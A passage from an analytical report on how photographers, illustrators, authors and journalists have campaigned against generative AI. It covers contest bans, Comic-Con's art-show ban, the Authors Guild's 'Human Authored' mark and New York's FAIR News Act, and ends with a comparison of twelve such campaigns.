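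The dispute showed how much photographers use AI themselves. Many argued that ordinary editing should not trigger the label, and they counted some uses of generative fill as ordinary. World Press Photo disqualifies any entry edited with generative fill, however small the change. These photographers wanted the word "AI" to apply to other people's pictures. Similarly, the record companies' trade bodies proposed a separate, milder "AI-Assisted" label.

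They had a better argument than self-interest. Removing a speck of dust doesn't change what a viewer would believe about the scene, but the same tool can remove a person from a crowd, which does. A rule based on that distinction would have to apply to every method, including the hand retouching that Detrich presumably relied on. It would also be much harder to automate, because a file can record which tool somebody used but not whether what they erased mattered.

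### Stalin's retouchers

Photographers' associations seem to have reached no common position on compulsory labels, and none appears to have sponsored anything like SAG-AFTRA's label laws. They have good reason to hesitate, since a law requiring a label on every picture edited with AI would cover much of their members' work. German associations discuss AI through a joint council, the Deutscher Fotorat, whose AI working group includes Eldagsen. Photographers' positions on contests are clearer. The photojournalists who signed the open letter wanted AI images excluded altogether, while Eldagsen wanted separate contests for them.

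People who find these exclusions naive reply that photography has always involved manipulation. World Press Photo made the same point in its original announcement, which mentioned faked nineteenth-century pictures and the rivals Stalin had removed from photographs. Photographers also choose where to point the camera and which frame to publish. The organizers of the Sony awards defended their Creative category by citing rayographs, which artists make without a camera by laying objects on light-sensitive paper.

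This argument is good for art, where nobody has to believe that the scene took place. It is weaker for news, because photojournalists' rules forbid the kind of retouching done for Stalin as firmly as they forbid generative fill. That retouching also took skill and time, while anyone can now make a convincing fake in seconds.

The critics are right, however, that an unaltered picture can mislead. A photographer can frame 30 protesters to look like a crowd of thousands, and her camera will still sign the file. World Press Photo has an outside research team investigate the circumstances in which each winning picture was made. That is feasible for the 42 winners of the 2027 contest, but no platform could do it for every picture its users upload.

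## Illustrators and the exclusion of AI images

Illustrators have no original camera file to show a contest jury, as news photographers do, and they lack actors' power to stop a production. Most sell their work piece by piece to publishers, game studios, advertising agencies and fans who commission portraits of favorite characters. American labor law gives employees, but not independent contractors, the right to bargain together, and freelancers who agreed on a minimum price could face an antitrust suit. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) found that 38 percent of the artists they surveyed worked in an industry with organized labor, and only 12 percent were members.

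Illustrators therefore had to put pressure on the companies that depended on them, or on people who admired them.

### The ArtStation protest

ArtStation is a website where artists, many of them in games and film, post portfolios for studios to look through. In early December 2022, AI images began to appear on its front page. On December 13, members started uploading the same picture, a large red "no" sign aimed at AI art, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). The illustrator Nicholas Kole and the costume designer Imogen Chayes did much to start the protest, according to GamesRadar's *ArtStation protests intensify after Epic says it won't ban AI images*. Within a week members had posted such pictures thousands of times, and a recruiter searching the site would have found page after page of them.

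Epic Games, which owns ArtStation, refused to ban AI images despite the protest. In an Artnet article that USA Art News reposted, ArtStation said that it did not want to become "a gatekeeper" and that neither it nor Epic had business deals with companies that make AI art generators. It offered a tag that artists could use to forbid AI training on their pictures. Artists had to add the tag themselves, as PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* pointed out, and some deleted their accounts. Carter (2022) reported in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform* that by December 23 ArtStation was hiding protest posts as breaches of its terms of service.

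The protesters' main argument was about consent. According to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*, they did not want a site they used for their careers to support images made by programs trained on artists' work without permission. The tag was a weak response because it could not protect pictures that AI companies had already copied. But the artists had little leverage, since studios hired through the site and deleting a portfolio hurt an illustrator more than it hurt Epic.

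### What the companies were afraid of

Some companies had already banned AI images for their own reasons. Getty Images, which licenses stock and news pictures, did so in September 2022, citing unresolved copyright questions. Its customers pay partly for the assurance that nobody will sue them over a picture. A year later Getty began selling an image generator trained on its own library, so its objection had been to images whose legal history it couldn't vouch for, not to AI images in general.

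Kickstarter, where people raise money from the public for comics, games and other projects, chose to label the use of AI. In December 2022 it stopped a campaign for an image generator called Unstable Diffusion after artists complained. From August 2023 it required anyone raising money to explain which parts of a project AI would make. Kickstarter takes a percentage of what each project raises, so labeling let it keep the fees from AI projects without losing the illustrators who also raise money there.

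Publishers of fantasy games had more to fear from their customers, many of whom care who painted the cards and rulebooks. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Magic: The Gathering*, told its artists in August 2023 not to use AI, after readers found that a freelancer had used it on pictures for a rulebook. The following January it insisted that humans had made an advertisement for *Magic*, then conceded days later that the picture had AI components. The ban made the company promise that every picture it bought was made without AI, which it could not check.

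Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, went from nearly banning AI content to requiring its disclosure. In 2023 its owner, Valve, rejected some games with AI art because the developers could not show that they held the rights. In early 2024 it began to accept such games if the developers disclosed the AI content. In January 2026 Valve narrowed the requirement to AI content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players" and to marketing material, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Developers no longer have to disclose tools that only save them time, such as coding assistants.

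The narrower wording makes sense for players but offers little to the illustrators who arguably have most to lose. Concept artists paint the sketches that guide a studio's character and landscape designs, which players usually never see. A studio could apparently generate all its concept art instead of hiring people to paint it, without having to label the game, as long as people made the final art. 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI* also criticizes weak enforcement. Even so, Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, has argued that AI disclosure makes no sense. Epic runs a rival game store, so he is not neutral, but so many studios' tools now include AI that the label may soon apply to most new games and tell buyers little.

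### Comic-Con changes its mind in a day

Illustrators won their quickest victory at San Diego Comic-Con. Since at least 2024 the convention's art show had accepted AI work if it was clearly marked as AI-produced and not for sale. In January 2026 Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who is also suing several AI image companies, posted about the rule, according to Comics Beat's *SDCC changes art show policy, bans AI created material*. Graphic Policy's *San Diego Comic-Con Quietly Updates its Art Show AI Policy Reversing Course* (2026) reported that less than 24 hours after furious artists began complaining, the organizers banned anything made with AI "either partially or wholly". GalaxyCon, Dragon Con and Emerald City Comic Con had already acted against AI art.

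The old rule had answered two of the profession's three arguments. It required a label, so no visitor was deceived, and it banned sales, so no exhibitor took a customer from a human artist, at least inside the show. Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy* reports in its title that the policy went unnoticed for two years. If labeled pictures that could not be sold had harmed the other exhibitors, one of them would presumably have noticed.

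The remaining reasons were consent and the question of who belongs in an art show. Both are serious, and the second resembles the photojournalists' complaint to World Press Photo. The convention also had strong commercial reasons to agree. It is built around people who draw comics, its separate sales area for artists already excluded AI work, and it lost perhaps a few exhibits to the ban. Epic, by contrast, would have had to police a site with more than three million users to enforce a ban.

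### The survey of 378 artists

Jiang and colleagues' survey is the best available account of how working illustrators see the exclusion of AI images, as long as readers remember who answered it.

Jiang and colleagues recruited 35 people through trusted artists and flyers at a professional convention, and 343 through posts on social media. The online recruits had to send a portfolio or similar proof that they had earned money from art. All of them responded between October 2025 and January 2026.

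In this group, 99 percent disliked generative AI, 92 percent strongly, and 85 percent never used it in their work. Seventy percent nevertheless came across AI images in their work at least weekly, often because a client sent one and asked for something like it. Three-quarters said AI had made their jobs or client base less secure, and 90 percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54 percent said their income had fallen. The gap may mean that losses are still to come, or that people are more pessimistic about the market than about their own finances.

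The pressure to use AI depended on the customer. Artists whose clients or bosses discouraged it were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with buyers, while those told to use it tended to be company employees. One illustrator said that publishing clients strictly enforced a ban but advertising clients were less concerned. This fits the bans themselves, which came mainly from businesses whose customers care who drew the picture.

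The sample probably exaggerates illustrators' refusal of AI. The researchers acknowledge that they presented the survey as a study of workplace effects, which attracts people with grievances, and that more than half the respondents lived in the United States. The lead researcher is also a professional illustrator who recruited through personal contacts, and each online recruit answered through a personal link. One respondent called being caught with AI art "a death sentence" for an illustrator, so those who use it quietly had good reason to ignore the survey or answer carefully. Sales records from image marketplaces that admitted AI pictures are better evidence of lost work than personal impressions.

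A much smaller study found more compromise. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Human End?*, interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, though a few dropped out. Many dismissed AI images as garbage in 2022. Later, some used AI for backgrounds, reference pictures and rough drafts for clients, but still did faces, final touches or their signature style themselves. Six of the 17 were hobbyists at the start, and the professionals worked in fast-moving trades such as game art, so they don't represent illustrators generally either. But a painter who generates a reference for a cloudy sky might break a rule against work made "partially" with AI, and the 378 include few such painters.

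### Proving that you drew it

When buyers will pay more for human work, an illustrator accused of using AI can lose her living, and the accusation is hard to disprove. Some artists in the American-led survey now record themselves drawing in case someone accuses them. Others keep sketches and layered files, which store a picture's outline, color and shading separately so that a suspicious client can inspect each layer.

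The finished picture is an unreliable guide to whether AI made it. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12,500 people in an online experiment could tell AI images from real ones about 62 percent of the time. On another benchmark, the best detection program was wrong in 13 percent of cases. If it were wrong equally often about human work, it would flag about six or seven of the 50 pictures an honest illustrator might post in a year.

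Shen and colleagues studied what one community did instead. In Chinese online groups where fans commission anime-style characters, someone who suspects an artist of using AI can challenge her to an "AI duidu", a bet that she can draw live:

1. The two sides agree on terms and usually each deposit money with a go-between, commonly two or three times the price of the commission.
2. The artist draws on a livestream. The accuser often chooses the subject, which the artist learns only once the stream has begun, so that she can't prepare an AI image to copy.
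3. Experienced artists and buyers compare the live drawing with the disputed one, then vote on whether she used AI for the original.
4. The go-between pays the winner and publishes the result.

Accusers usually win. In one case, each side put up 800 yuan, and 252 of 287 voters decided against the artist. One interviewee guessed that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves, though another thought that people rarely challenge an artist whose work looks sound. Only three of the 17 interviewees were accused artists, so the study may have missed innocent ones.

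The trial tests whether someone could have drawn a picture, not whether she did. It catches a beginner who sells polished AI images as her own, but a skilled painter who used AI to save time will pass, and an honest artist who freezes in front of 500 strangers may fail. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her. Others avoided making the corrections any illustrator makes, in case they looked suspicious. Refusing the challenge also counts against an artist. One go-between ran off with the money, and one accused artist went to the police over the abuse she received.

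Still, the buyers have a real grievance. They could get an AI picture almost free and choose to pay for someone's time and care, so an artist who secretly generates the picture has cheated them. Some also fear that artists will feed the buyers' original character designs into an AI system without permission, which would give those buyers a second complaint. The deception claim is stronger here than in any advertisement with a synthetic performer. Ordinary fraud law would cover the deception, but hardly anyone will sue over a commission worth a few hundred yuan. Most of the interviewees defended the trials as a deterrent, though much of the burden falls on honest artists.

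### The copyright rule

American law grants copyright only to works with a human author, a rule that favors illustrators and that they did not have to protest to get. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested it in 2019 by applying to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", with his AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it, as Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts.

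Jason Allen's case is harder than Thaler's, because Thaler claimed no creative part in the picture. Allen won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with the image generator Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts, and then altered in Photoshop. The Copyright Office offered to register his alterations if he disclaimed the generated image. He refused and sued. In January 2026 the Office asked the judge to rule in its favor, arguing in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that prompts had not given Allen control over what Midjourney produced. The case was still pending in March, according to Mayer Brown (2026), and no ruling seems to have followed by early December.

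Allen compares his use of AI to the use of a camera. The comparison is partly right, because the Supreme Court held in 1884 that a photographer could own the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, whose pose, clothes and lighting he had arranged. But Allen's prompts look more like a client's emails to an illustrator, and a client who sends 600 emails about a painting doesn't become its painter. People who use AI generators may have a stronger claim to authorship as the tools give them finer control, but nobody has yet said how much control is enough.

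Illustrators benefit from the rule that copyright requires a human author, but they did not bring it about. The Copyright Office traces the rule to the first American copyright act, of 1790, and courts had refused to treat animals, nature and divine spirits as authors before the AI cases. Artists were among those who sent the Office more than 10,000 comments on AI before it published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). But the report applied old principles, and the lawsuits were brought by people who wanted copyright for AI work.

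The exclusion gives illustrators only a limited benefit. A game publisher that generates a dragon may be unable to stop a rival from printing the same dragon on T-shirts, so it has a reason to pay someone to draw one. An advertising agency that needs a picture for a week has no such reason. Companies can also have a person rework a generated image and claim copyright in the parts that person changed, and the Copyright Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI. Anyone may also copy images that nobody owns, and few other authenticity rules give the public such a concrete benefit.

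### Who the bans shut out

Defenders of AI art object that bans exclude people who cannot draw because of a disability, and newcomers who never had the time or money to learn. Jiang and colleagues partly answer this objection. A quarter of their respondents identified as disabled, and the researchers suggest that freelance art may suit people whom ordinary workplaces serve badly, and that AI may therefore harm disabled artists by taking that work away. But everyone in the survey had already earned money from art, so it can't show how many people would start making pictures if they could use AI without being shunned.

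A convention could exempt entrants who need AI because of a disability, but its organizers would then have to ask for medical details and judge them. The old Comic-Con rule avoided that problem by letting anyone exhibit AI work if it was labeled. Newcomers fare worst in the live trials. One accused artist learned only after losing that finishing the drawing was not enough to win.

The other common objection is that nobody can enforce a ban. Comic-Con's rule makes the art show's coordinator the "sole judge" of doubtful entries, but she has no better way than anyone else to tell whether an image was made with AI. Publishers can demand layered files, but artists in the Chinese groups no longer trusted recordings of the drawing process, because people could fake them with AI. An unenforceable rule may still deter people who would be ashamed to break it, but it also rewards people who break it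 without shame, because they can sell AI images at the price of handmade ones.

Artists answer both objections with the argument from ArtStation. Someone's wish to make pictures, however sympathetic, doesn't entitle a company to build the tool from other people's paintings without their consent. This is a good answer to the makers of generators trained that way, and one illustrator in the survey gave up Midjourney after learning how its makers had gathered their images. But Comic-Con's rule makes no exception for work from generators trained only on licensed pictures, which suggests that consent isn't the whole objection.

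## Authors and journalists

Writers have even less evidence than illustrators to show a suspicious customer how their work was made. An illustrator's layered file records how a picture was made, but a finished chapter looks the same whether its author typed it or pasted it.

Book authors and journalists have responded differently to AI-generated writing. The Authors Guild created a mark that authors put on their own books, while journalists' unions persuaded New York's legislature to pass a bill that would make news companies label AI-written news. The difference comes largely from whom each group works for. Novelists deal with publishers alone or publish their own work, and their new rivals are strangers who use chatbots, while reporters face competition from software that their own employers may buy.

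### How a book gets the mark

The Guild began issuing its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025, at first only to members and only for books by a single author, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025). Since March 2026 anyone who publishes a book in the United States has been able to apply:

1. The author proves who she is. Guild members did this when they joined. Others go through an identity-checking company and pay $10 a title.
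2. She enters the book's details.
3. She signs a license agreement promising that humans wrote the text. Any co-author has to sign too.
4. She receives a numbered logo for the cover, the copyright page and advertising. Readers can look the title up in a public database.

The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* explains how much help from AI an author may accept:

| Use of AI | Guild's rule |
|---|---|
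| Correcting spelling and grammar word by word | Allowed |
| Making an index or suggesting a title | Allowed |
| Brainstorming and outlining | Allowed "only at a very high level" |
| Developing characters and plot | Outside the "spirit" of the mark, even if no generated text remains |
| Rewriting full sentences | Not allowed |
| Generating the cover | Not allowed on a cover that carries the mark |

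The Authors Guild seems to have tightened these rules. When it opened the program to everyone, it accepted the use of AI for outlining and for anything else that did not generate text. A novelist who took her whole plot from a chatbot but wrote every sentence herself would have qualified. The Guild now disapproves of this practice but does not quite exclude it. Most readers would probably want to know that the plot came from a chatbot.

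The Guild checks authors' identities, limits each author to ten titles a year, and asks the public to report misuse. It doesn't check the text itself, saying it knows of no truly reliable way to do so. An author who lies breaches her license, infringes the Guild's trademark, and may be committing consumer fraud.

The Guild rejects the complaint that its registration scheme is just an honor system, pointing out that publishers rely on authors' signed promises in every book contract. But a publisher that discovers a lie can demand its advance back, whereas a reader who paid $15 is unlikely to sue, so the Guild would have to. It says enforcement could easily cost six figures. Members register for free and non-members pay $10 a title, so raising $100,000 would take 10,000 non-member registrations.

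The checks prevent someone who uploads hundreds of generated books under invented names from registering them all, but an established author who let a chatbot write a third of her only novel this year would pass every check.

By March 2026, members had put the mark on thousands of books. The Guild openly calls it a "competitive advantage" for authors, though nobody seems to have measured whether it increases sales.

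Britain has several similar marks. The Society of Authors, the British writers' union, handles Human Authored registrations for books published there. Books by People, a company that launched its "Organic Literature" stamp in 2025, certifies publishers instead of individual authors. It asks them about their practices and tests samples of their books, rather than relying only on a signed declaration. The same year, the publisher Faber printed "Human Written" on Sarah Hall's novel *Helm*, relying on its own reputation.

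### What Amazon asks and readers don't see

Labeling human-written books may seem backwards, since buyers need to recognize the AI-generated ones. The Guild agrees, and says it has pressed since 2023 for laws and retailer policies that would require labels on books with significant AI-generated text. It says its members wanted a way to distinguish their work in the meantime.

Amazon already collects much of the information such a label would need. Since September 2023 it has required people who use its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, to declare AI-generated text, images and translations when they upload a book. Amazon doesn't show these answers to shoppers.

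Amazon and the Guild also classify AI use differently. If a chatbot drafts a chapter and the author rewrites it heavily, she must declare it to Amazon. If she drafts the chapter and a chatbot polishes every sentence, Amazon calls the result "AI-assisted" and requires no declaration, but she could not honestly use the Guild's mark. A public label based on Amazon's definition would therefore miss many books that the Guild considers partly machine-written.

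Amazon takes a share of each sale, so it has little reason to display an AI label that might put buyers off. But it relies on authors to report their own AI use, and a public label would also give dishonest authors a stronger reason to lie.

### A novel withdrawn on suspicion

In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and withdrew the British one. Readers had been complaining online that the prose looked AI-generated. Ballard denied using AI herself and told *The New York Times* that an acquaintance who edited an earlier, self-published version had used it.

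AI text detectors performed poorly when publishers first needed them. OpenAI's detector recognized only 26 percent of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones, and the company withdrew it in July 2023. That year Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent as AI-written.

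Detectors have improved since. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best commercial detector made hardly any mistakes on longer passages. The Guild is therefore probably too pessimistic about detecting books written entirely by a machine.

Partial use is much harder to prove. Suppose a detector is wrong about one human passage in 200. A 90,000-word novel contains 300 passages of 300 words, so the detector would flag one or two passages in a typical novel written without AI. A few flagged pages are therefore not proof of AI use. Flags through most of a book are hard to explain by chance, but the detector might consistently misjudge the writer's style, as the exam essays show.

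Even a perfect AI detector could not have shown whether the novelist or her editor introduced any AI-generated sentences in *Shy Girl*. The Guild's license avoids this question by making the author vouch for the text, whoever changed it, so authors who hire freelance editors risk being held responsible for their editors' use of AI.

### What the newsroom unions asked for

Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act (FAIR News Act) in July 2025. She and Assemblymember Nily Rozic launched it publicly in February 2026 with the backing of the NewsGuild, North America's largest journalists' union, as well as SAG-AFTRA and the guilds that represent writers and directors.

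The original bill, published as the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), had six main provisions:

| Provision | Whom it mainly helps |
|---|---|
| A label at the top of news content "substantially" created by generative AI | Readers |
| Review before publication by a person who can change or reject the generated material | Readers and editors |
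| Safeguards for confidential sources and material that AI systems could reach | Sources, and readers who depend on them |
| Notice to staff about which AI tools the company uses to create content, and why | Staff |
| No AI training on journalists' work without notice, consent and a chance to bargain over pay | Staff |
| No dismissals, reduced hours or transfer of duties because of AI | Staff |

An editor's review would help readers if it caught invented quotations and wrong figures, but the bill set no standard for thoroughness. An editor who approved 200 stories in an eight-hour shift, spending less than two and a half minutes on each, would have complied.

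A reporter who uploads a recorded interview to a transcription service may be sending a whistleblower's name to another company. That risk exists even at a newspaper that never publishes AI-generated text, so the provision on protecting sources was barely an authenticity rule.

The limits on replacing staff protected jobs most directly. Read literally, they would have stopped a newspaper from using software for transcription that an assistant used to do. Readers would benefit only if the saved job produced reporting they would otherwise miss. They could lose out if the paper couldn't afford both the assistant and a reporter to cover city council meetings.

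The unions' fear for jobs was reasonable. A regional branch of the Communications Workers of America, the NewsGuild's parent union, pointed out that Business Insider had announced mass layoffs in 2025 alongside its plan to embrace AI fully. These announcements, however, aren't evidence that Business Insider misled its readers.

The unions presented all these provisions as protection for both journalists and the public in the Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026). They wanted a law even though some newsrooms already had AI terms in their contracts. The Freelancers Union wrote that the vast majority of freelancers had no such protection.

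### Six provisions become one

At a rally in Albany on May 6, 2026, the bill's sponsors and the unions were still promoting review by an editor and protection of sources, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGAE, SAG-AFTRA, DGA & NewsGuild Rally Albany* (2026). By May 28 the sponsors had removed everything from the bill except the label. On June 1 they added penalties of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one, which the attorney general could seek in court. BillTrack50's *NY S08451* (2025) lists the dates of these versions and of the bill's passage on June 5.

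The Senate had approved it 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1. The NewsGuild of New York (2026) called it "an important first step".

The sponsors of the New York act cut its job protections but kept the findings that had introduced them. In the final State Senate text, legislators still declare that government has "a strong interest in the preservation of human news work". The findings in SB 1050, California's 2026 law on synthetic performers in advertisements, do not mention jobs. A publisher challenging the New York act on First Amendment grounds would probably quote its findings early in the lawsuit.

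An exemption that was in the bill from the start may matter more than the cuts. News content needs no label if it is "eligible for copyright registration", which requires human authorship. The New York State Broadcasters Association told stations in its *NY Legislative Update* that the law's practical effect "may be minimal", because nearly everything they broadcast is eligible.

Suppose an AI system summarizes a town's budget. If an editor checks every figure and publishes the summary unchanged, the summary needs an AI label, because checking facts doesn't make her its author. If she rewrites it in livelier prose without checking anything, it probably doesn't need one. A publisher can therefore avoid the label by paying for a rewrite but not for fact-checking, which readers of a budget story need more.

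### The publishers' objections

The broadcasters mainly complain that liability depends on whether AI was used, not on accuracy. A correct traffic bulletin written by AI would need a label, even though a careless one written by a person would not. They also object that a station could be liable for running a national agency's story without knowing that AI had written it. Legislators could easily have fixed this by copying the "actual knowledge" condition from New York's advertising law.

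Other critics focus on the word "substantially", which the bill doesn't define. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) predicts that editors will either label everything to be safe or stop using AI, and that small newsrooms will suffer most. Twenty unlabeled summaries could cost a local newsletter up to $96,000.

Labeling every use of AI would not help readers. For example, Janoski's *New Jersey bill seeking to restrict media use of AI*, which a reader-funded news site published about a similar proposal, ended with a note that AI had spellchecked the article.

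The press freedom objection is more serious. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that officials who make decisions for newsrooms will be tempted to "skew public discourse". The attorney general could seek a court order against a news organization without proving that a missing label had harmed anyone.

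The weakness of AI detection makes this worse. Detection software proves little about a short news story, so an attorney general who wanted to show that AI had written it would need drafts, internal messages and perhaps the reporter's exchanges with a chatbot. The bill lets the office subpoena them. An attorney general whom a newspaper had criticized could use that power to search through its unpublished work, even if she never won a penalty.

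News also has stronger constitutional protection than advertising. AEI's *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. A court that treated the FAIR label as interference with editorial judgment would probably reject it, though a short factual notice would intrude much less than a candidate's reply.

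### What the unions answer

Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, replies that publishers' AI guidelines are unenforceable and that publishers can change them at will. He is right, but the final bill doesn't make them enforceable either. A newspaper that dropped its rule requiring editors to review generated stories would break no law as long as it labeled them. Rottman suggests protecting collective bargaining instead, since union contracts contain the strongest AI rules in newsrooms. That would help the staff of *The New York Times* more than it would help freelancers.

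Fahy's best example of harm was a website that reported in 2025 that her bill had passed, when she had only introduced it. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports that she told the Senate the site listed no directors and that AI had clearly generated the article. The article was deceptive, but the attorney general would struggle to fine an unidentified publisher. Established newspapers are easier to find but less likely to report a vote that never happened.

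Fahy also cites a figure from broadcasters that more than 76 percent of Americans worry about AI "stealing or reproducing" journalism. That worry is about AI companies taking reporters' work without permission, so it supports the case for requiring consent. Labels on a newspaper's own stories wouldn't address it.

The publishers have money at stake too, and they support some rules about AI. That June they and the broadcasters backed another New York bill, which would ban "stealth crawlers", programs that hide their identity while copying news sites. Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) quotes the broadcasters' president supporting the bill. News companies wanted AI firms to disclose when they collect news, but resisted having to disclose their own use of AI to write it. The two positions are legally consistent, since naming a bot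 involves no editorial judgment, but both also save the publishers money.

### On the governor's desk

Governor Hochul has until December 31, 2026, to sign or veto the act, and she had apparently not announced a decision by early December. If she signs on the last day, the act will take effect on March 1, 2027.

In June *The Post-Journal* thought Hochul was likely to sign the FAIR News Act, since she had just praised the advertising label as "simple, honest disclosure". In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reported her objections that the bill covered all generative AI systems "regardless of context", including those producing artistic work, and might be unconstitutional. That bill had also passed almost unanimously,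 so the lopsided votes for the FAIR News Act are little guide to its chances. The act is narrower than the bill she vetoed, but it regulates the press, which has a better constitutional argument than a chatbot company.

### Who pays

An author who uses the Human Authored mark spends her own time and sometimes money to get it, and she risks a lawsuit if she has lied. If readers ignore the mark, she has spent at most $10 and need not register her next book. But each marked book makes unmarked ones look slightly more suspicious, including those by honest authors who won't send their identity documents to a verification company.

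A compulsory AI label puts publishers that use AI at a disadvantage. It costs little to print but may drive readers away. In a 2023 experiment, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that people trusted news less when a label attributed it to AI, even though they did not judge the articles less accurate or fair. The label would therefore probably discourage publishers from using AI, as the unions hope, but partly through stigma.

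A newspaper that publishes AI-written articles is competing with the journalists it employs. If a local paper loses readers because it labels a sports roundup as AI-written, it has less money for a journalist's salary. The label helps her only if the publisher responds by paying a person to write the roundup, and a paper that turned to AI because it was short of money may drop the roundup instead.

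## When campaigns won binding rules

In this comparison, a rule is binding if a court, an arbitrator or an official can enforce it. New York's labeling requirement for advertisements is binding, but Comic-Con's ban on AI art is not, because the organizers adopted it in a day and could drop it just as quickly. Six of the twelve campaigns below won a binding rule, and the journalists' campaign will be the seventh if Governor Hochul signs their bill.

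| Campaign | Leading claim | Rule sought | Rule obtained | Organized opponents | Exemptions and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy farmers, 1877–1950 | Deception, later livelihood | Taxes and bans on margarine | Federal tax, state color bans | Margarine makers, later cotton and soybean growers | Dyed butter exempt; tax officials enforce |
| Cinema musicians, 1930 | Livelihood | Live music in cinemas | None | Cinema owners | None |
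| Recording musicians, 1942–44 | Livelihood | Royalty on records | Royalty paid into a union fund | Record companies | Contract |
| Recording musicians, 2026 | Consent | Consent and pay for AI training | None by early December | Major record labels | None |
| Actors in advertisements, 2025–26 | Deception | Label on synthetic performers | Laws in New York and California | Advertisers, tech companies, studios | Film trailers exempt; fines |
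| Screenwriters, 2023 | Livelihood | No AI writing | AI cannot count as a writer | Studios | Writers may use AI; arbitration |
| Film actors, 2026 | Livelihood | A full fee for each synthetic performer | Bargaining and a test of "additional value" | Studios | Figures with human voices exempt; arbitration |
| Voice actors, 2024–26 | Consent | Control over cloned voices | Laws in Tennessee and California; federal bill blocked | Online speech groups, tech trade bodies | News and satire largely exempt; mostly private lawsuits |
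| News photographers, 2023 | What a prize certifies | No AI images in a contest | Contest ban | None | Organizers disqualify |
| Illustrators, 2022–26 | Consent | Bans on AI images | Bans at conventions and some publishers | Epic Games | Organizers decide |
| Authors, 2023–26 | Deception | Labels on AI-written books | Their own voluntary mark | None openly | Author's signed promise |
| Journalists, 2025–26 | Deception and livelihood | Label, editor's review, job protection | Label only, if the governor signs | Publishers, broadcasters | Copyrightable work exempt; attorney general enforces |

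The "leading claim" column involves some judgment, since nearly every campaign used more than one.

### Who could stop work

The screenwriters' 2023 strike is the best evidence that strikes win rules, since the studios had offered them only annual meetings before it. Petrillo's recording ban worked similarly.

Some campaigns won binding rules without a strike. Actors in commercials won a say over AI training, which screenwriters failed to get in nearly five months on strike. No one went on strike for the laws on labels and cloned voices either. Strikes are little use to novelists, who have no employer to put pressure on.

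### An argument that legislators could adopt

The actors' label laws fit this explanation well. New York's label bill, which had a consumer argument behind it, became law on its second try, while the union's tax-credit bill, which relied on an argument about jobs, seems not to have passed.

California's bill on AI-generated doctors doesn't fit this pattern. It had a better consumer argument than the actors' bill but stalled on the day that bill advanced. Other laws need no consumer argument. On September 30, 2026, Governor Newsom signed several that he openly presented as protection for workers, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). One of them, SB 947, stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) point out in *California Leads the Way With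 New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state has such a ban.

The difference may be that a limit on how employers fire people, unlike a compulsory notice, mostly avoids the First Amendment.

### Opponents who were weak or satisfied

Senator Ashby's two bills on digital replicas allow a comparison that is close to an experiment. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that put a duty on companies selling cloning tools and signed the one without that duty. Similarly, New York's broadcasters helped write the state's advertising law once it exempted radio.

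A campaign can satisfy most of its opponents and still fail. One senator was able to block the federal NO FAKES Act even though major technology firms supported it. California's label law, by contrast, passed easily despite testimony against it from the studios' association and the technology lobby, who opposed it even though it exempted film trailers.

### A rule cheap enough to concede

New York's journalists asked for six measures and won only the labeling requirement, which costs publishers the least. Film actors also got less than they sought in their contract. The studios refused a fee on every synthetic performer but accepted a test whose key phrase nobody defined.

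The biggest record companies held out for more than two years against the royalty that Petrillo won in 1944, which they would not have done if it had been cheap. Congress imposed the margarine tax on people who never conceded anything.

What a rule would cost the other side seems to me the best guide to how strong it will be, though not to whether a campaign gets one. It is also the easiest explanation to misuse, because if the only evidence that a rule was cheap is that the other side accepted it, the explanation can never be proved wrong. A fair test would estimate the cost before talks begin, which nobody seems to have done for any of these campaigns.

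### Twelve cases and sixteen combinations

Each of the four explanations is either present or absent in a given campaign, which makes sixteen possible combinations. There are only twelve campaigns, and several share the same combination, so the table cannot show which explanation accounts for the outcomes.

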